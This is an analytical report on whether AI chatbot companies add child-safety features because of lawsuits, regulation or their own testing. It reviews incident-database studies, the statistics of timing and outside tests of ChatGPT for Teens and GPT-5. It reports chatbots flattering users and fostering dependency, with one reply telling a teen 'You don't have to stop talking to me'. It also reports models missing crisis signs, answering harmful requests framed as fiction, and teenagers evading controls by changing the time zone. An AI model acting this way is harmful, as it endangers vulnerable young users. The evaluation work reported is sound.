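Wood could not establish what had driven recent safety changes at AI companies. According to Posos Devrani, Wood suggests that US court cases over children's suicides and state laws, passed or proposed, may have contributed.

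British and European law is a weaker candidate explanation for safety changes at AI chatbot companies than at social media companies. The UK's Online Safety Act covers search engines and services where users share content with each other, so some standalone chatbots may fall outside it. The regulator has not updated the design code for AI, and the EU's AI Act does not presume that a system is high-risk because children are likely to use it. LSE reports that AI companies often set their own standards as a result. But it also describes regulation as a likely driver of new measures across a group of services that includes AI platforms. That conclusion is more confident than the one Posos Devrani reports.

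The suggestion about court cases fits the dates for Character.AI and OpenAI, but Wood's method wasn't designed to test it, since he classified changes and did not measure how long after lawsuits they came. A better test would compare AI companies that families had sued with similar companies that they hadn't. If both groups added the same protections at about the same time, a lawsuit against one company would matter less than something all of them faced, such as an expected state law. However, a company may also add a safeguard because a competitor was sued, which would weaken the comparison.

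Like the other newcomers in the sample, the AI services mostly added default protections, but 5Rights Foundation still calls the protection of children who use chatbots "patchy and incomplete". A service can add several safeguards in two years and still have large gaps if it started with almost none.

### What follows an AI incident

A list of safety changes leaves out every incident after which a company changed nothing. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) avoids that problem by starting from the incidents. It covers all 1,060 complete entries submitted before December 2024 to AIAAIC, a volunteer-maintained public repository of AI controversies. Three researchers read through the entries, then developed ten categories of response from a sample of 200 entries with substantial responses. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, applied the categories to the whole set. An incident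 could have several responses or none.

| Response | Incidents | Share of 1,060 | Most frequent actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement by those responsible | 541 | 51.0% | AI companies (489) |
| Investigation | 357 | 33.7% | Regulators and governments (220) |
| Lawsuit or other legal action | 176 | 16.6% | Affected users (84) |
| Removal of content or product recall | 121 | 11.4% | AI companies (97) |
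| Fine, ban, dismissal or other penalty | 114 | 10.8% | Regulators and governments (101) |
| Design change | 112 | 10.6% | AI companies (109) |
| Public outcry | 95 | 9.0% | General public (70) |
| Change in law or policy | 79 | 7.5% | Regulators and governments (54) |
| Compensation | 65 | 6.1% | AI companies (53) |
| Product or feature discontinued | 47 | 4.4% | AI companies (39) |

AI companies issued statements about four and a half times as often as they changed a design. The statements included apologies, promises and denials. When Tesla faced a lawsuit over a crash, for example, it released vehicle logs to suggest that the driver was at fault. Xiao and colleagues conclude that companies are more likely to manage perceptions than to make structural or corrective changes. The gap is large enough to take seriously, although the count may miss design changes that companies didn't make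 public.

The table also supports the earlier impression that regulators have more immediate power than private plaintiffs. Regulators and governments brought far fewer lawsuits than affected users did, but they imposed nearly all the penalties, and their cases were much more likely to have concrete consequences. Few of the lawsuits were resolved during the study period.

These figures cover AI in general, including incidents involving facial recognition, driver assistance and faked images as well as chatbots. The incidents include Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI, but the data end before the Raines sued OpenAI and before most of the chatbot safety changes of 2025 and 2026.

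Popchanovska and colleagues used a larger and more recent collection, with 9,705 entries from AIAAIC and two other databases. They gave a language model, GPT-5-mini, one news article for each entry and had it list the actions people took after the incident. The model found none in 2,803 entries, and a formatting error lost another nine. It then gave each of the remaining 6,893 entries up to five labels from a list of 32.

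Legal or regulatory action appeared in 33.5% to 44.6% of the labelled entries, depending on the database. Restrictions on a system or its use appeared in 19.5% to 25.2%, and denial or avoidance in 3.3% to 4.4%. These figures exclude the 29% of entries with no reported response, so they would be lower as shares of all incidents.

The figure for legal action is high partly because the researchers count the filing of a lawsuit as a response. In a study of lags, the Raines' suit would be a trigger, but here it counts as a response to their son's death. The legal share therefore reflects how often outsiders put pressure on companies more than how companies reacted. The figure for restrictions comes closer to measuring company reactions, and it is broadly in line with the earlier study, where design changes, removals and discontinued products appeared in at most 26% of incidents. The definitions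 differ, but in both studies only a minority of incidents led to a product change that outsiders could see.

Denial is probably more common than 3% or 4%. Popchanovska and colleagues acknowledge that silence and delay rarely produce a news article. Their definition of denial also excludes legal defences raised during a lawsuit, so OpenAI's argument that Adam Raine's use of ChatGPT was unforeseeable would not count.

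### How reliable the labels are

Both teams checked the language model's coding against people's. Xiao and colleagues had three people code 200 incidents. The three coders agreed with one another on 93% of the actions, and the model matched them on 87%. That is good enough for common responses but less reassuring for rare ones. If the model wrongly recorded a discontinued product in 2% of the incidents that didn't have one, about 20 of the 47 recorded cases would be mistakes. Errors on that scale couldn't explain the gap between statements and design changes, but they could seriously distort the figure for discontinued products.

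Popchanovska and colleagues had two people label 300 entries without seeing each other's answers. They report agreement in two ways. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C),

where A is the share of decisions on which the two people agreed and C is the share on which luck alone would have made them agree. With 32 possible labels and 300 entries, each person made 9,600 yes-or-no decisions. The two agreed on about 95% of them, but chance alone would have produced about 79%, because most labels don't apply to most entries. Kappa was therefore 0.76, which researchers conventionally call substantial agreement.

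The other measure, the Jaccard index, divides the number of labels both people assigned by the number that at least one of them assigned, so it ignores labels that neither used. It was 931 out of 1,417, or 0.66. The two people chose exactly the same labels for only 81 of the 300 entries. The model's labels matched each person's more closely than the two people's labels matched each other, so the model's labels are about as consistent as one could expect.

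Consistent labels can still be wrong. The model and the two people saw only the names of the categories, not their definitions. One entry was labeled a denial because an executive had answered a protester with "I heard your protest, thank you." Another entry, about ChatGPT falsely describing a Norwegian man as a murderer, was labeled as restricting a system, but the restriction in the article was Apple's suspension of an unrelated news-summary tool. Errors like these matter little in a total of several thousand entries, but they make it risky to use a single entry as evidence about a company.

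Using one article per entry is a bigger problem for studying timing. The article was usually the first one linked to the incident, so it often appeared before the company had time to do much. As a result, the method captures quick promises but often misses slower repairs. Popchanovska and colleagues found only promises from OpenAI in the entries on Adam Raine's death, including one to help users reach trusted contacts. OpenAI took more than eight months to release that feature, so an article from the week of the lawsuit could not have mentioned the release.

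It can also link a change to the wrong event. One entry concerns a study in which researchers posed as vulnerable teenagers and got harmful instructions from ChatGPT. The article also mentioned that OpenAI had changed how ChatGPT handled personal problems and added reminders to take breaks. The entry lists these changes among the responses to the study, but they followed broader criticism of how ChatGPT treated people in distress.

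### Why public records favour visible reactions

Companies usually record retraining, adversarial testing and changes to monitoring only internally, while lawsuits, regulators' orders and settlements are often public. A company that fixes a fault before anyone is hurt may have no reason to mention it. After an incident, a company needs to reassure customers and officials, and journalists are already asking what it will do.

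Counts based on news reports can greatly overstate the share of safety changes that companies make because of outside pressure. Suppose a company makes 100 safety changes in a year, 20 because of outside pressure and 80 because of its own testing. Journalists report 18 of the 20, because they are already following those stories, but only eight of the 80. A researcher working from the news would find 26 changes and classify 18 of them, or 69%, as reactive, when the true share is 20%.

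OpenAI says it loosened its criteria for reporting users to the police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, but the public learned of the change only afterwards. If that account is right, a count based on news reports would date the change too late and treat it as a response to the shooting, when the company had made it on its own initiative.

Company announcements have a different bias, because companies choose what to publicise and a parental control is easier to explain than an adjustment to a classifier. That may account for some of the tools in Wood's second count. He tried to get around this by asking companies directly, but only eight of the 50 he wrote to for the first report replied, and they gave limited information. For the second report he received five replies, and several large platforms said they lacked the resources to answer.

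Safeguards that companies weaken or remove are even harder to count. Wood collected changes that companies announced as improvements, so his total would not fall if a company quietly removed a protection. If the Raines are right that OpenAI twice removed suicide-prevention safeguards, a count of its announced improvements would overstate how much safer ChatGPT had become.

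## What close timing can and cannot prove

Whether a lawsuit caused a safety feature announced days later depends on what the company would have done if no one had sued, which nobody can observe. The short gap is good evidence that the lawsuit caused the feature only if other explanations are unlikely. The dates might match by chance, the company might already have been building the feature, or the harm behind the lawsuit might have prompted it directly. The company might also have announced the feature earlier than planned without changing its engineers' work.

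### Coincidence

A company that often announces safety changes will make some of those announcements just after a lawsuit, whatever its reasons. Suppose it makes them at random, once every 14 days on average. The chance of at least one announcement in a period of t days is then

1 − e^(−t/14),

which is about 39% for the week after a lawsuit and about 7% for a single day. The assumed rate is roughly realistic. Between 4 August 2025 and 20 January 2026, OpenAI published posts about the safety of teenagers or distressed users on at least seven dates, including OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) on 18 December. At one post every 24 days, the chance of a match within a week would still be about 25%. Some of those posts may have been responses to the Raine suit, however, so a fair baseline would have to come from an earlier period.

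A match within a week is therefore weak evidence. Even if every lawsuit led to an announcement within seven days, a match would be only about 2.5 times as likely as by chance. Someone who initially considered the lawsuit and coincidence equally likely explanations should raise the probability of the lawsuit to about 72%. A same-day match could justify raising it to about 94%.

The chance of three independent same-day matches is about one in 3,000. If a researcher had picked three lawsuits in advance and found that result, coincidence would be very hard to believe. But people usually notice the matches first and pick the cases afterwards. Suppose a company faces 50 lawsuits, hearings and damaging news stories over a few years. Luck alone would produce three or four same-day matches on average, and the chance of at least three is about 68%. An article about the best three would look damning,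 but it wouldn't show that outside pressure caused the safety changes.

Close timing is also weaker evidence of a link when lawsuits, hearings and news stories are frequent. Plaintiffs and states filed 13 complaints against OpenAI in two days in October 2026, so a safety announcement that week would have followed a lawsuit whatever its cause. The timing of changes after the Raine suit is stronger evidence because that suit was the first of its kind against the company.

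### Work already under way

Most features take weeks or months to build, so a company that releases one within days of a lawsuit has usually started earlier. The clearest example is Character.AI's separate model for teenagers, where published reports support the company's claim of an earlier start. Before the Texas suit of 9 December 2024, Futurism had reported the company's promise to give under-18s a model of their own, with tighter rules. *Character.AI Unveils Future Roadmap* (Wang, 2024) described the same promise on 14 November, 25 days before the families sued. OpenAI makes a similar claim about its parental controls, but no comparable public record supports it.

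Outside pressure, such as a lawsuit or public ridicule, can speed up a safety project that is already under way. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was already working on tests for sycophancy when users ridiculed the April 2025 version of GPT-4o, and that the company concluded it had to speed up. If a lawsuit brings a safeguard forward from December to September, users get three more months of protection, even though the company would have built it anyway. Measuring that effect requires the company's original schedule, which companies rarely publish.

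### The harm as a common cause

A death, or a fault that affects many users, can lead to a lawsuit and, separately, lead the company to fix its product. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the Times that the strange emails of March 2025 "got it on our radar", months before the Raines sued. The company then worked on making its models less flattering, while some people harmed by the earlier versions, or their families, went to lawyers. Some of the improvements and lawsuits could therefore have the same origin, without either causing the other.

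If the harm itself prompts a company to make changes, those changes should follow the date when staff learned of the harm, however long the family takes to sue. Character.AI says its safety work began about two months after Sewell Setzer's death. That timing would fit the idea that his death led to both the safety work and the lawsuit if the company knew of the death by then, but there is no public evidence that it did.

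A common cause can also affect a whole industry. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that the companies involved described to investors before and after each one. Companies began to disclose many kinds of AI risk at about the same time after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which the paper attributes to a shared shock rather than to any single rule. Someone who looked at one company and one incident could easily have concluded that the incident caused the disclosure. Only about 1% of incidents led to a revised disclosure that referred to the product, technology or harm involved. The study measures disclosures to investors, not product changes, but the same mistake is possible with safety features.

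### Publicity and engineering

A company can publish a post in an afternoon, so a lawsuit can easily change when it announces a safety feature without changing when it releases the feature. For example, OpenAI raised the idea of Trusted Contact on the day of the Raine suit and released it more than eight months later.

The shortest lags may be the weakest evidence about engineering. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) compares changes in AI companies' privacy policies with 18 product launches and regulatory actions. Policy changes tied to a launch often appeared at the same time as the product because the company had prepared them together. Changes after regulatory action took longer. OpenAI expanded its policy about a month after Italy's ban, and xAI added a section for Europe nearly three months after Ireland's regulator went to court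 over the use of Europeans' data to train Grok. Some events, such as a US executive order on AI, had no visible effect.

These matches are "correlations rather than proof of cause", according to the study. If safety features follow a similar pattern, a same-day announcement probably means the company had a text ready or knew what was coming. A newly designed response would take weeks, and other possible triggers have usually occurred by then.

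### What a better study would look like

No published study appears to test systematically whether lawsuits affect when AI companies introduce safety features. The natural method is an *event study*, which compares what happens around a set of dated events with what normally happens.

The researchers would define what counts as a trigger before listing every one over several years, including those after which the company did nothing. Other researchers, who had not seen that list, would compile the safety changes, including those that weakened protection. In October 2025, for example, less than two months after the Raines sued, Altman said ChatGPT could be friendlier again because the company had dealt with the serious mental health problems. The same month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and a linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by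 5% by the end of the year.

Even a small study could show that chance was an unlikely explanation if lawsuits had a large effect. If safety announcements came at random, averaging one every two weeks, about eight of 20 lawsuits would be followed by an announcement within seven days. Thirteen or more would be followed that quickly only about 2% of the time.

The researchers would then repeat the count for *placebo dates*, on which nothing relevant happened. If announcements followed these dates just as often, the timing would give no reason to credit the lawsuits. *The Efficiency Costs of Information Assurance in AI-Enabled Labor Markets* (2025) uses this kind of test to analyse a LinkedIn policy on AI training data. The policy's apparent effect on the labour market was no longer statistically significant when its starting date was moved back a year. For chatbot companies, a date a few weeks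 earlier would be better, since a young company may have announced little of any kind a year before.

Random shuffling can also test whether a pattern could be due to chance. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had already disclosed the relevant type of risk before 45% of incidents. They then shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents within each year, 1,000 times, and got the same 45%, so that figure alone was not evidence that companies had anticipated particular harms. For harms to society such as disinformation, the real figure was 1% and the shuffled figure was 29%, a gap that chance could not explain. A study of lawsuits could shuffle their dates in the same way and see how often random dates produced lags between lawsuits and safety changes as short as the real ones.

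Companies that nobody had sued would help to separate a lawsuit's effect from trends across the industry. Suppose a company makes two safety changes in the six months before a lawsuit and six in the six months after it, while a similar company without a lawsuit goes from one to three. The estimated effect is

(6 − 2) − (3 − 1) = 2

extra changes, where a simple before-and-after comparison would give four. This assumes that the two companies would otherwise have followed the same trend. It also gives too low an estimate if the second company improves its product for fear of being sued next.

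Facial analysis software provides an incomplete comparison of this kind. The Gender Shades audit, published in February 2018, named IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese product Face++ for misjudging the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. All three released new versions within seven months and cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not covered, still misjudged the gender of 31% and 23% of darker-skinned women that August. This suggests that naming companies worked, but the audit provides no earlier error rates for Amazon and Kairos, so they might have improved as well.

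Researchers should run the analysis twice, once with announcement dates and once with release dates. If lawsuits shifted only the announcement dates, their main effect would be on publicity.

A study of chatbot lawsuits could miss a real effect because so few companies have been sued. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows the same difficulty with self-driving cars. It tested whether 17 events, including crashes, new rules and company decisions, changed the number of reported incidents. None had a significant effect after a correction for the number of tests, which is necessary because 17 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have a 58% chance of producing at least one false alarm. But the data covered only 75 incidents in 128 months, and more than half of those months had none, so even a fairly large effect could have gone unnoticed.

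### Stronger evidence than dates

A company's own admission is the best public evidence, particularly when it is specific and embarrassing. OpenAI's letter to Canadian ministers about the Tumbler Ridge shooting was both, which makes coincidence unlikely. A vaguer statement that a company has listened to parents or regulators is weaker evidence, because it makes the company look good whether or not it is true. An admission also covers only what it mentions. OpenAI's statement that recent cases had led it to speak sooner explained when it published a post, but not why it created the parental controls.

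The next kind of evidence is a close match between a complaint and a fix, which is stronger when the fix is unusual. The Raines asked for parental controls, and OpenAI released some within five weeks, but such controls were already common on social media and an obvious addition for any company. If OpenAI had agreed as quickly to the independent audits they also wanted, few people would have doubted the connection. The match was poor in the Texas case, where the families wanted a shutdown and the company offered a model for teenagers. The best match is probably in Italy, where the regulator published its conditions and OpenAI met many of them by the deadline.

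Evidence that a fix was available earlier ranks third. It can rule out the explanation that engineers happened to finish just then, but it doesn't show what ended the delay. For example, Anthropic's 2022 sycophancy test suggests that OpenAI could have built its own well before April 2025, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI finally hurried. This kind of evidence is most useful when the fix is trivial and the lag is short. Meta, for instance, deleted passages from its chatbot rules after a reporter asked about them, and a long engineering project could not explain the timing of that change.

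### Safety work that came before the lawsuits

On 4 August 2025, OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) announced reminders to take a break from long ChatGPT sessions, and OpenAI released them the same day. The Raines sued 22 days later, so the filing of their suit cannot have caused the change. The reminders are a counterexample to the claim that OpenAI adds safeguards only after a family sues.

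The reminders are a weaker counterexample to the broader claim that OpenAI acts only under outside pressure. Newspapers had already begun to report on users' delusions, and OpenAI acknowledged in its post that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise "signs of delusion or emotional dependency". The idea also needed little research, since Instagram had introduced similar reminders in 2021. It seems most likely that press criticism affected the timing, though OpenAI's own concern about its models may have contributed. The reminders also make the Raine suit look a little less decisive, because they show that OpenAI was already adding protections for distressed users and would probably have added more.

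OpenAI's study of emotional reliance with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is harder to attribute to outside pressure, because the idea dates from the launch of ChatGPT's new voice, five months before Megan Garcia sued Character.AI. Early testers of the voice had thanked the chatbot more often than usual and told it "I'll miss you" when testing ended. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used software to analyse more than three million conversations, alongside a survey and a month-long trial. According to OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the purpose was "to stay ahead of emerging challenges".

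OpenAI's study is good evidence against the idea that the company avoided studying the risk until someone sued. It published the results in March 2025, including a link between heavy use and worse outcomes that a plaintiff could now quote. But the research didn't itself protect users. OpenAI introduced break reminders, an obvious response to a finding about heavy use, 136 days later, after the press criticism. The study also excluded anyone who said they were under 18, the group at the centre of many of the later lawsuits.

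Safeguards that no outside event preceded are easier to find in years with few such events. OpenAI says that since early 2023 it has trained its models not to give instructions for self-harm and to respond with empathy. That was well over a year before Garcia's suit, though OpenAI gave no exact date and made the statement on the day the Raines sued. How chatbots treated people was already drawing some outside attention in early 2023. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used OpenAI's technology, had made threats and told a Times columnist that it loved him, which started a discussion inside OpenAI about models that manipulate users.

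The 2021 ban on developers using OpenAI's tools for adult content is probably the better example. It followed the internal argument about Replika, before families began suing chatbot companies over suicides. Replika users' complaints informed OpenAI's staff but put little pressure on the company. However, OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT, so it gave up much less with this ban than it would have later by placing a similar limit on its own chatbot.

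## Tests of whether the added safeguards work and last

A safeguard that a company rushed out before a hearing may work better than one its engineers planned for years. Outside testers have posed as teenagers or people in distress to check whether safeguards work. In these tests, OpenAI's newer models have mostly done better than the alerts, timers and age checks the company built around them.

### ChatGPT for Teens

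The most detailed test is *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), by the Youth AI Safety Institute, which is part of Common Sense Media. The institute tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in the five weeks before OpenAI launched the teen version in August 2026, then repeated the same prompts from late August to late September, running more than 4,000 in all. On 7 October it rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s and urged OpenAI to keep them off ChatGPT.

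Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reported that a child safety institute found failures in five areas: alerts to parents, crisis referrals, friend-like language, homework tools and age prediction. ChatGPT generally did not assist with suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and it refused explicit sexual role-play. But it got the worst rating, largely because it too often failed to point teenagers to help. The institute expects a chatbot to do so for at least 95% of the prompts that call for it, and ChatGPT fell short on suicide and self-harm, on psychosis and mania, and on disordered eating.

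To find out what triggers an alert to parents, testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account and posed as four teenagers in crisis. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all included explicit statements about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, but none triggered an alert. The institute received only four alerts in the rest of its testing, all on accounts with weeks of such conversations. It concluded that alerts depend on an account's history, not on how serious a single conversation is.

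According to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), OpenAI offered another explanation, saying that most of the testing may have ended before the controls were active. It told the institute that alerts start working only about three hours after a parent and teenager link their accounts, and it later added this to a help page. The institute replied that some of its accounts had been linked for more than three hours, but it didn't say how many.

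The accounts that produced alerts had both a long history and an old link, so either could explain the alerts. A tester could find out which by linking a new account, waiting a day and then describing a crisis. Even if OpenAI is right, a worried parent who linked the accounts one evening would have received no alerts for the first three hours and no warning of the gap.

The alerts that do arrive may have become faster. Common Sense Media (2025) found in October that they often took more than 24 hours. Before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, one alert took three hours and another took three days. After the launch, two alerts each came within an hour, but four alerts are too few to establish a trend. The eating-disorder alerts that OpenAI announced on 18 August began 23 days later, on 10 September.

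### Crisis referrals before and after the launch

Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental health prompts called for a referral to outside help. The institute compared ChatGPT's replies to those 201 prompts before and after the launch.

| Share of replies that | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| named a specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
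| gave any hotline, professional or general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| suggested a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| used urgent language such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |
| named a hotline, on suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| named a hotline, on depression | 63% | 3% |
| named a hotline, on substance use | 4% | 58% |

The fall from 77% to 74% amounts to about six replies, which chance could easily explain. The drop in hotlines, about 20 replies, is harder to attribute to chance. The institute's clinicians still judged much of the advice sound, and in some areas better than before. The institute also acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen version may not have caused the drop.

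*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that its own larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline information displayed to under-18s over the same period. Both sides could be right, because OpenAI may have counted hotline messages rather than the share of crisis conversations that included one. In that case, the increase might only mean that there were more such conversations. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the share.

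OpenAI may have removed useful questions from ChatGPT's crisis replies while trying to address an earlier complaint. In October 2025, Common Sense Media criticised ChatGPT for ending replies with questions that kept teenagers talking. Before the 2026 launch, nearly all its crisis replies still contained a question, and many were useful, such as whether the teenager felt faint. Afterwards, only 13% contained one, and the institute criticised the loss of these safety checks.

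Other problems look more like carelessness. During a simulated psychotic episode, ChatGPT asked the tester which of two replies from a new version they preferred. User ratings had contributed to the sycophantic update of April 2025, which makes it particularly unwise to ask for them from someone losing touch with reality.

### Controls that teenagers can get around

ChatGPT's Study Hours let a parent choose when a teenager's new chats start in a tutoring mode. ChatGPT then puts "@study" before each message, but the teenager can delete it. When testers deleted it, ChatGPT completed every assignment. In 80 homework tests with the tutoring mode off, ChatGPT showed a reminder to use it 91% of the time but did the work every time. Before the launch, it did the work in about 80% of tests.

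OpenAI says it deliberately made Study Hours flexible after consulting education experts and teenagers. That is a reasonable choice for homework, and its help page describes the feature accurately. The weaknesses in the other controls are harder to defend. A teenager can get around Quiet Hours, when ChatGPT should be unavailable, by changing the device's time zone. Testers saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in single chats of more than 150 messages. Three-hour sessions split across several chats produced no reminders.

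The written rules for conversations with minors also had little visible effect on friend-like language. The institute ran 168 prompts about personal relationships and development on the accounts of a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, before and after the launch, and got mostly the same replies. When a tester said friends were worried about how much the tester talked to ChatGPT, it answered both times, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

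Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it assesses, which could make it lenient. It also campaigns for children's safety, which could make it harsh. Its prompts and counts are therefore more useful than its overall rating. That rating also isn't comparable with the "high risk" rating it gave ChatGPT in October 2025, because the tests have since expanded.

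Even accurate tests of parental controls overstate the protection most teenagers get, because the testers link the parent and teen accounts themselves. Before running its tests, the Youth AI Safety Institute argued in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that such controls don't help most families because people don't understand or adopt them.

### Age limits

The teen settings apply to an adult account only if OpenAI works out that its user is a child. To test this, the institute registered several accounts to 19-year-olds and used them as a young teenager would, asking about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. Testers sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats over seven days. None of the accounts switched to the teen version, even when testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

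OpenAI told Fried that its system deliberately relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks, during which users get some extra protections, though weaker ones than in the teen version. A seven-day test can't show that the system would have failed by the end of the second week. But a crisis can develop in much less than two weeks, and a child who lies about their age could go without the full protections for that long, or perhaps longer by opening another account.

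The Family Online Safety Institute tested the earlier parental controls in November 2025 with a simulated teenager's account. It found weak age assurance and delays before settings took effect, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*.

Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s appears to have had no comparable independent test, though one would be fairly simple to run. Testers would register as adults, behave like teenagers, and record how many accounts Character.AI blocked and how long that took. They would also need to record how many adults using the service normally were blocked, because a system that blocked everyone would catch every child. A ban leaves fewer features to check than a teen version does, but it doesn't protect any child the age check misses.

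### GPT-5 compared with GPT-4o

In October 2025, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, the model it had replaced. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems. It also gave advice suited to a person's symptoms rather than a generic recommendation to call a crisis line. But it could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation.

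Vasan's praise makes the later hotline figures harder to interpret, because a reply with specific advice may be more useful than one with a hotline number. But referrals to specific professionals also fell in 2026, and a teenager planning suicide needs the number whatever else the reply contains.

*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025), a study from the MIT Media Lab, also found that GPT-5 handled simulated crises well. The researchers started from 18 reported cases of serious harm and generated 2,160 variations with users of different ages, sexes and incomes. They fed the users' messages to four models, producing 157,054 exchanges, and had another model rate whether each reply made further harm more or less likely. On average, 86.7% of GPT-5's replies were rated as improving the situation, compared with 57.2% for the next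 best model. GPT-5 did worst with simulated users who were becoming addicted to a chatbot, at 71.6%.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the lab's finding as an improvement, but the published study compares GPT-5 with other developers' models, not with GPT-4o, so it doesn't measure how much OpenAI's models had improved. The researchers also used GPT-5 to write the scenarios and the users' messages, and a smaller GPT-5 model to grade the replies, which may have favoured GPT-5. However, they tested the models without system prompts, so GPT-5 did well without some of the protections that ChatGPT adds.

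The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, got the opposite result. Landymore reports in *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds* that GPT-5 gave harmful replies to 63 of 120 prompts, compared with 52 for GPT-4o. If the models were equally safe and the replies were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. OpenAI objected that the group had used the developer version, which lacks some of ChatGPT's safeguards, and had tested it before an update in early October.

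These results need not conflict. The Stanford and MIT teams looked mainly at how the models responded to people who seemed unwell, while the campaign group tried requests such as asking for a fictional suicide note. A model can get better at recognising distress and still be too willing to answer a dangerous question presented as fiction. On balance, the evidence favours GPT-5, particularly for users who describe their symptoms openly.

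### Distress that emerges slowly

Many of the lawsuits involve conversations that lasted weeks or months. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), another joint project with the Stanford lab, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI on 13 mental health conditions. All four often responded appropriately to a single clear message about suicide or self-harm. They did much worse when symptoms emerged over several messages, and with conditions such as eating disorders and psychosis.

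*Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) isolated the effect of gradual disclosure. The researchers wrote an ordinary 21-message conversation in which a user asks for help with things like cooking and replying to a friend, and also reveals five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, either one at a time or all in the last message. Three experienced mental health support workers decided what a good final reply would be. The researchers ran more than 7,400 conversations with six models.

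GPT-5.5 and models from xAI, DeepSeek and Meta met the support workers' standard in 26% to 59% of conversations when the signs came together, but in only 3% to 6% when the same signs were spread out. Two Claude models from Anthropic did better, meeting it in 68% to 97% of conversations when the signs came together and 59% to 87% when they were spread out. The large gap in the other models is therefore avoidable.

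In the MIT tests, by contrast, GPT-5 did better as conversations went on, with its share of helpful replies rising from 76.4% in the first stage of a crisis to 93.0% in the fourth. But the simulated users also became more obviously ill, which made the danger easier to recognise. Peart and colleagues kept the signs the same and changed only when they appeared, so their study is the better test of gradual disclosure. Both studies suggest that models most often miss subtle signs.

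A direct comparison of OpenAI's models used simulations of 15 exchanges in which recognizing the signs of suicide risk depended on cultural knowledge. GPT-5 mentioned the risk in 41.7% of replies, compared with 8.3% for GPT-4o. This was a large improvement, but GPT-5 still did not mention the risk in most replies.

Companion chatbots face a different problem, because a user may keep pressing a character to behave badly. In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) had one model play such a user in 1,300 situations and tested ten models, including that one, as the companion. On average, the share of unsafe conversations rose from 9.8% after one exchange to 28.1% after seven. GPT-4o mini, a small version of GPT-4o, reached 49.8%, while the newer GPT-5.6 Luna reached 5.4%. The researchers tested the underlying models, not companion apps, so their results don't show how safe Character.AI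 is.

Seven or 21 exchanges are very few compared with the months Adam Raine spent talking to ChatGPT. OpenAI has conversations of that length and could measure how well its safeguards work in them, but simulating them would be slow and expensive for outside testers.

### Instagram's older safety tools

Instagram has been adding safety tools for teenagers for much longer than chatbot companies have, and more of its tools have been in place long enough to fail. Fairplay's report *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* covers tests of 47 of the 53 safety features that Meta listed for Instagram. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director, and the research group Cybersecurity for Democracy ran the tests in the first half of 2025 and that July. They set up accounts for teenagers, parents and strangers, and tried to use or get around each feature.

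Only eight of the 47 features, or 17%, worked as advertised and without limitations. Nine reduced harm but had notable gaps, and the other 30 were ineffective or no longer available. Fairplay campaigns for stricter laws, so it has an interest in finding failures. The list also counts Meta's announcements, some of which described changes to an existing tool, so the 30 failures may involve fewer than 30 tools.

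One of the discontinued features was "Take a Break", a reminder that Instagram promoted the day before its head testified to the Senate in December 2021. It had disappeared by 2025, though Meta still listed it. Teen Accounts now include a similar reminder, which prompts teenagers to leave the app after 60 minutes of use in a day.

### The October 2025 loosening

Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder than GPT-4o and that they had lost a friend. In mid-October 2025, Altman said ChatGPT could be friendlier again. OpenAI let users choose a friendlier personality and planned to allow erotic conversations for adults, reversing a policy from the Replika years.

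The tests from that month only partly supported Altman's claim that the company had dealt with the serious mental health problems. GPT-5 was probably safer than GPT-4o, but the Stanford psychiatrists had found that GPT-5 missed patterns in long conversations, and Common Sense Media still rated ChatGPT "high risk". OpenAI also planned to ask a new council of outside experts how erotic content might affect users' wellbeing. Ideally, it would have settled that question before announcing its plan for such content.

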